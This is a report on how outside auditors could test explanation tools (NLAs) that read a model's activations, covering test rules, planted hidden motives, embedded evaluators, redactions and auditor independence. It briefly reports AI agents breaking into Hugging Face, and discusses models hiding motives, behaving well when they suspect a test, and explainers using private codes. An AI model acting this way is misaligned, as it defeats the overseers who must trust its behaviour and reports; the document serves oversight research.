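An audit needs a statement specific enough to test, such as "On logs of coding agents, at most 40% of claims about themes are false," rather than "the explanations are mostly reliable." The auditor also needs a rule that accounts for chance. Under one possible rule, the method passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 40%, fails if it lies above, and otherwise gets no verdict. If the judge finds 36% of 400 independent claims false, the interval runs from about 31% to 41%, so there is no verdict. If the judge finds 36% of 1,000 claims false, the interval runs from about 33% to 39%, and the method passes. If the developer and the auditor settled the rule after seeing the 36%, they could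 argue for either outcome.

The auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the texts beforehand to show that they weren't changed after the results were seen. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes it. Once the auditor releases the texts, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare. The texts should be newer than the target's training data and include the kind of material the developer uses the method on. For an audit tool, that means agent logs, which the auditor may have to write because real logs contain customers' data.

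To check claims about a model's thinking, the auditor needs facts planted in the model as well as texts. Suppose the developer trains ten versions of a model and gives five of them a hidden motive that the auditor chose. Someone who doesn't know which five have the motive reads the explanations and tries to pick them out. There are 252 ways to pick five from ten, so guessing would get all of them right only 0.4% of the time. Unlike the search for the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5, this design also measures how often explanations suggest a motive that isn't there. But it only covers planted motives, which may be easier to detect than natural ones.

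The new reconstructor should be trained on descriptions that the audited verbalizer did not write, so that it cannot learn any private code the verbalizer uses. This training requires activations but not the developer's reconstructor. Because people can sometimes recover part of a text from its activations, the auditor can avoid a privacy problem by using activations from their own texts.

If failing results can go unpublished, a developer could commission several audits and mention only the best. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad method, the chance that at least one of five passes it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A public registry that lists each audit before it starts would show how many there were.

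Retesting matters for NLAs because an explainer may be applied to a model that has changed since the explainer was trained. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Anthropic typically trains its NLAs from early snapshots of a Claude model. They saw NLAs transfer well between differently trained versions of the same model but did not study this carefully. Anthropic published its count for Opus 4.6 in May, and by September it was using an NLA to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. An auditor could run a small fixed set of checks on each new version and repeat the full test if the results shifted.

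### Why auditors want to work inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. And models may recognize that they are being tested. Apollo adds that final-version testing could not have caught the recent break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. (Apollo is itself preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

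Of the reasons to give auditors access to a model's internals, evaluation awareness is the most closely connected with explanations. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour won't reveal this, so an auditor may want to read its activations. But an auditor who reads them through an NLA with an unknown error rate won't know how far to trust the explanations, which is a good reason to test the NLA first.

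In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that much of what companies say about safety is specific enough to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. A false-claim rate is specific enough to check, but the claim that NLAs can detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested is closer to the kind she criticizes, because nobody has stated what error rate would refute it.

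Cotra's own example is METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which she contributed to. The report included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. An audit of explanations would need to publish at least the judge's prompt, because how the judge splits and grades claims can change the rate a lot.

### Rules and standards

The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models give external evaluators a part in assessing systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal from its AI Office, which oversees these models, to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free of managerial,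 financial or operational influence from the company whose model they evaluate.

The office presented the proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July, published its response to their comments in October, and says its views may still change. The Commission's summary doesn't mention interpretability. An evaluator with a high score could be very good at testing whether a model helps with weapons but have no experience checking explanations.

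The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) is an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations. It calls for independent evaluators who keep editorial control, several evaluator organisations with different expertise embedded in each company, and transparency about methods and findings. It also says evaluators should be protected from retaliation and have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees.

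The letter doesn't mention interpretability either, but the demand for equal access would cover much of what an NLA audit needs. Equal access includes the systems, data and tools that a company's senior staff use for comparable risk assessments. Anthropic uses NLAs in its own assessments, so an evaluator with equal access should be able to run them. Equal access alone would not require anyone to measure how often NLAs are wrong.

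The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations from the same forum. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to December 2025. As its full title indicates, it sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluators. An auditor who met those conditions would still need a measurement protocol.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators are to verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes.

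In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting company, will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

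In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work under such an arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, with equipment, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

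One of these categories covers information about model architectures, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). This could affect an audit of NLAs, because the audit would have to describe the layer the NLAs read. But Anthropic has already published that layer's position as a fraction of the network's depth, and publishing a table of false-claim rates would disclose nothing about the architecture.

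Redactions have mattered more in other work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which evidence was missing. It also partly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreeing that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but saying it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is evidence that an embedded evaluator can contradict its host, but readers who can't inspect the missing evidence have to take much of the argument on trust.

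Anthropic did not list checking explanation methods among Accenture's tasks, and Amodei did not mention it when describing the evaluators' role. Evaluators may well read NLA explanations when assessing a model's alignment, but if they don't test them, they would be relying on Anthropic's own figures for how accurate the explanations are. The METR team seems to have the kind of access a full audit would require, if Anthropic and METR agreed to add one to its work.

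### Cost

The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took 576 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per hour, that is about $1,700, which a university group could afford. Training one for a frontier model would cost far more, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive for the largest models.

An auditor doesn't need to train a new NLA to measure an existing one. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so 1,000 explanations come to about 500,000 tokens, which would cost $12.50 at an assumed $25 per million tokens. Human labor costs more, since checking 1,000 claims against their texts takes 50 hours if each check takes three minutes. The planted models and the new reconstructor add to the cost, so an auditor with little money could begin with claims about input texts and leave the rest for later.

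AI agents have made outside tests practical for one person by reducing the programming work. For example, Sood designed an audit of two released NLAs, and Claude Code implemented and ran the experiments. However, an auditor who uses Claude to test Anthropic's methods should have someone check the code, because Anthropic's own model wrote it.

### Security and leaked tests

Developers have good reason to keep all copies of their weights on their own systems. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. The May activity included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it described both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

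Working on the developer's computers avoids this risk but creates another, because the developer controls the machines that produce the results and could, in principle, swap in a better verbalizer during the test. The auditor can record a hash of the weights at the start and check later that the developer's own investigators use the same file. The later check requires some access to the production system, which an embedded team might have but a visiting one might not.

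The developer's computers have to process the auditor's secret test texts, so the texts are no longer secret after one test. The developer might then train on them by accident, since logs sometimes end up in training data. The auditor can use new texts each time and publish the old ones, but then a change in the rate might only mean that the new texts are harder or easier.

An open NLA with fixed weights can serve as a reference. Suppose a Claude NLA invents 30% of its claims on last year's texts and 45% on new ones, while the open NLA invents 60% on both. The new texts are evidently no harder for the open NLA, so the 15-point gap suggests the old texts have leaked into training. If the open NLA's rate had also risen, to 75%, harder texts would be the more likely explanation.

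### Auditors who depend on the audited

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR also has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but the comparison is weak with respect to authority because a bank cannot remove its examiners.

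In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in AEF-1. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to an evaluator may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't address the fear of losing access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody offers money for a good result.

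Disclosure helps readers judge how serious such ties are. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce received no money directly from AI developers, had done no paid evaluations by November, and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a company from evaluating its models. It also develops explanation methods, including the one with a list of concepts. If Transluce audited NLAs, its donors at Anthropic and its rival method could bias it in opposite directions.

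The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that companies pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. A company could not choose a friendly auditor, and an auditor who reported bad results would not depend on that company for more work. But the fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected a poor result could decline to take part. The proposal covers AI auditing in general, so the clearinghouse would need separate standards for explanation methods.

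The protocol offers some protection even without such an institution. An auditor who has published the rule for passing can't quietly relax it, and one who releases the texts, explanations and verdicts afterwards lets others recount the false claims. Outsiders couldn't repeat the steps that required Claude's activations, but they could check the counts for claims about the input text, where an auditor's leniency would be hardest to hide.
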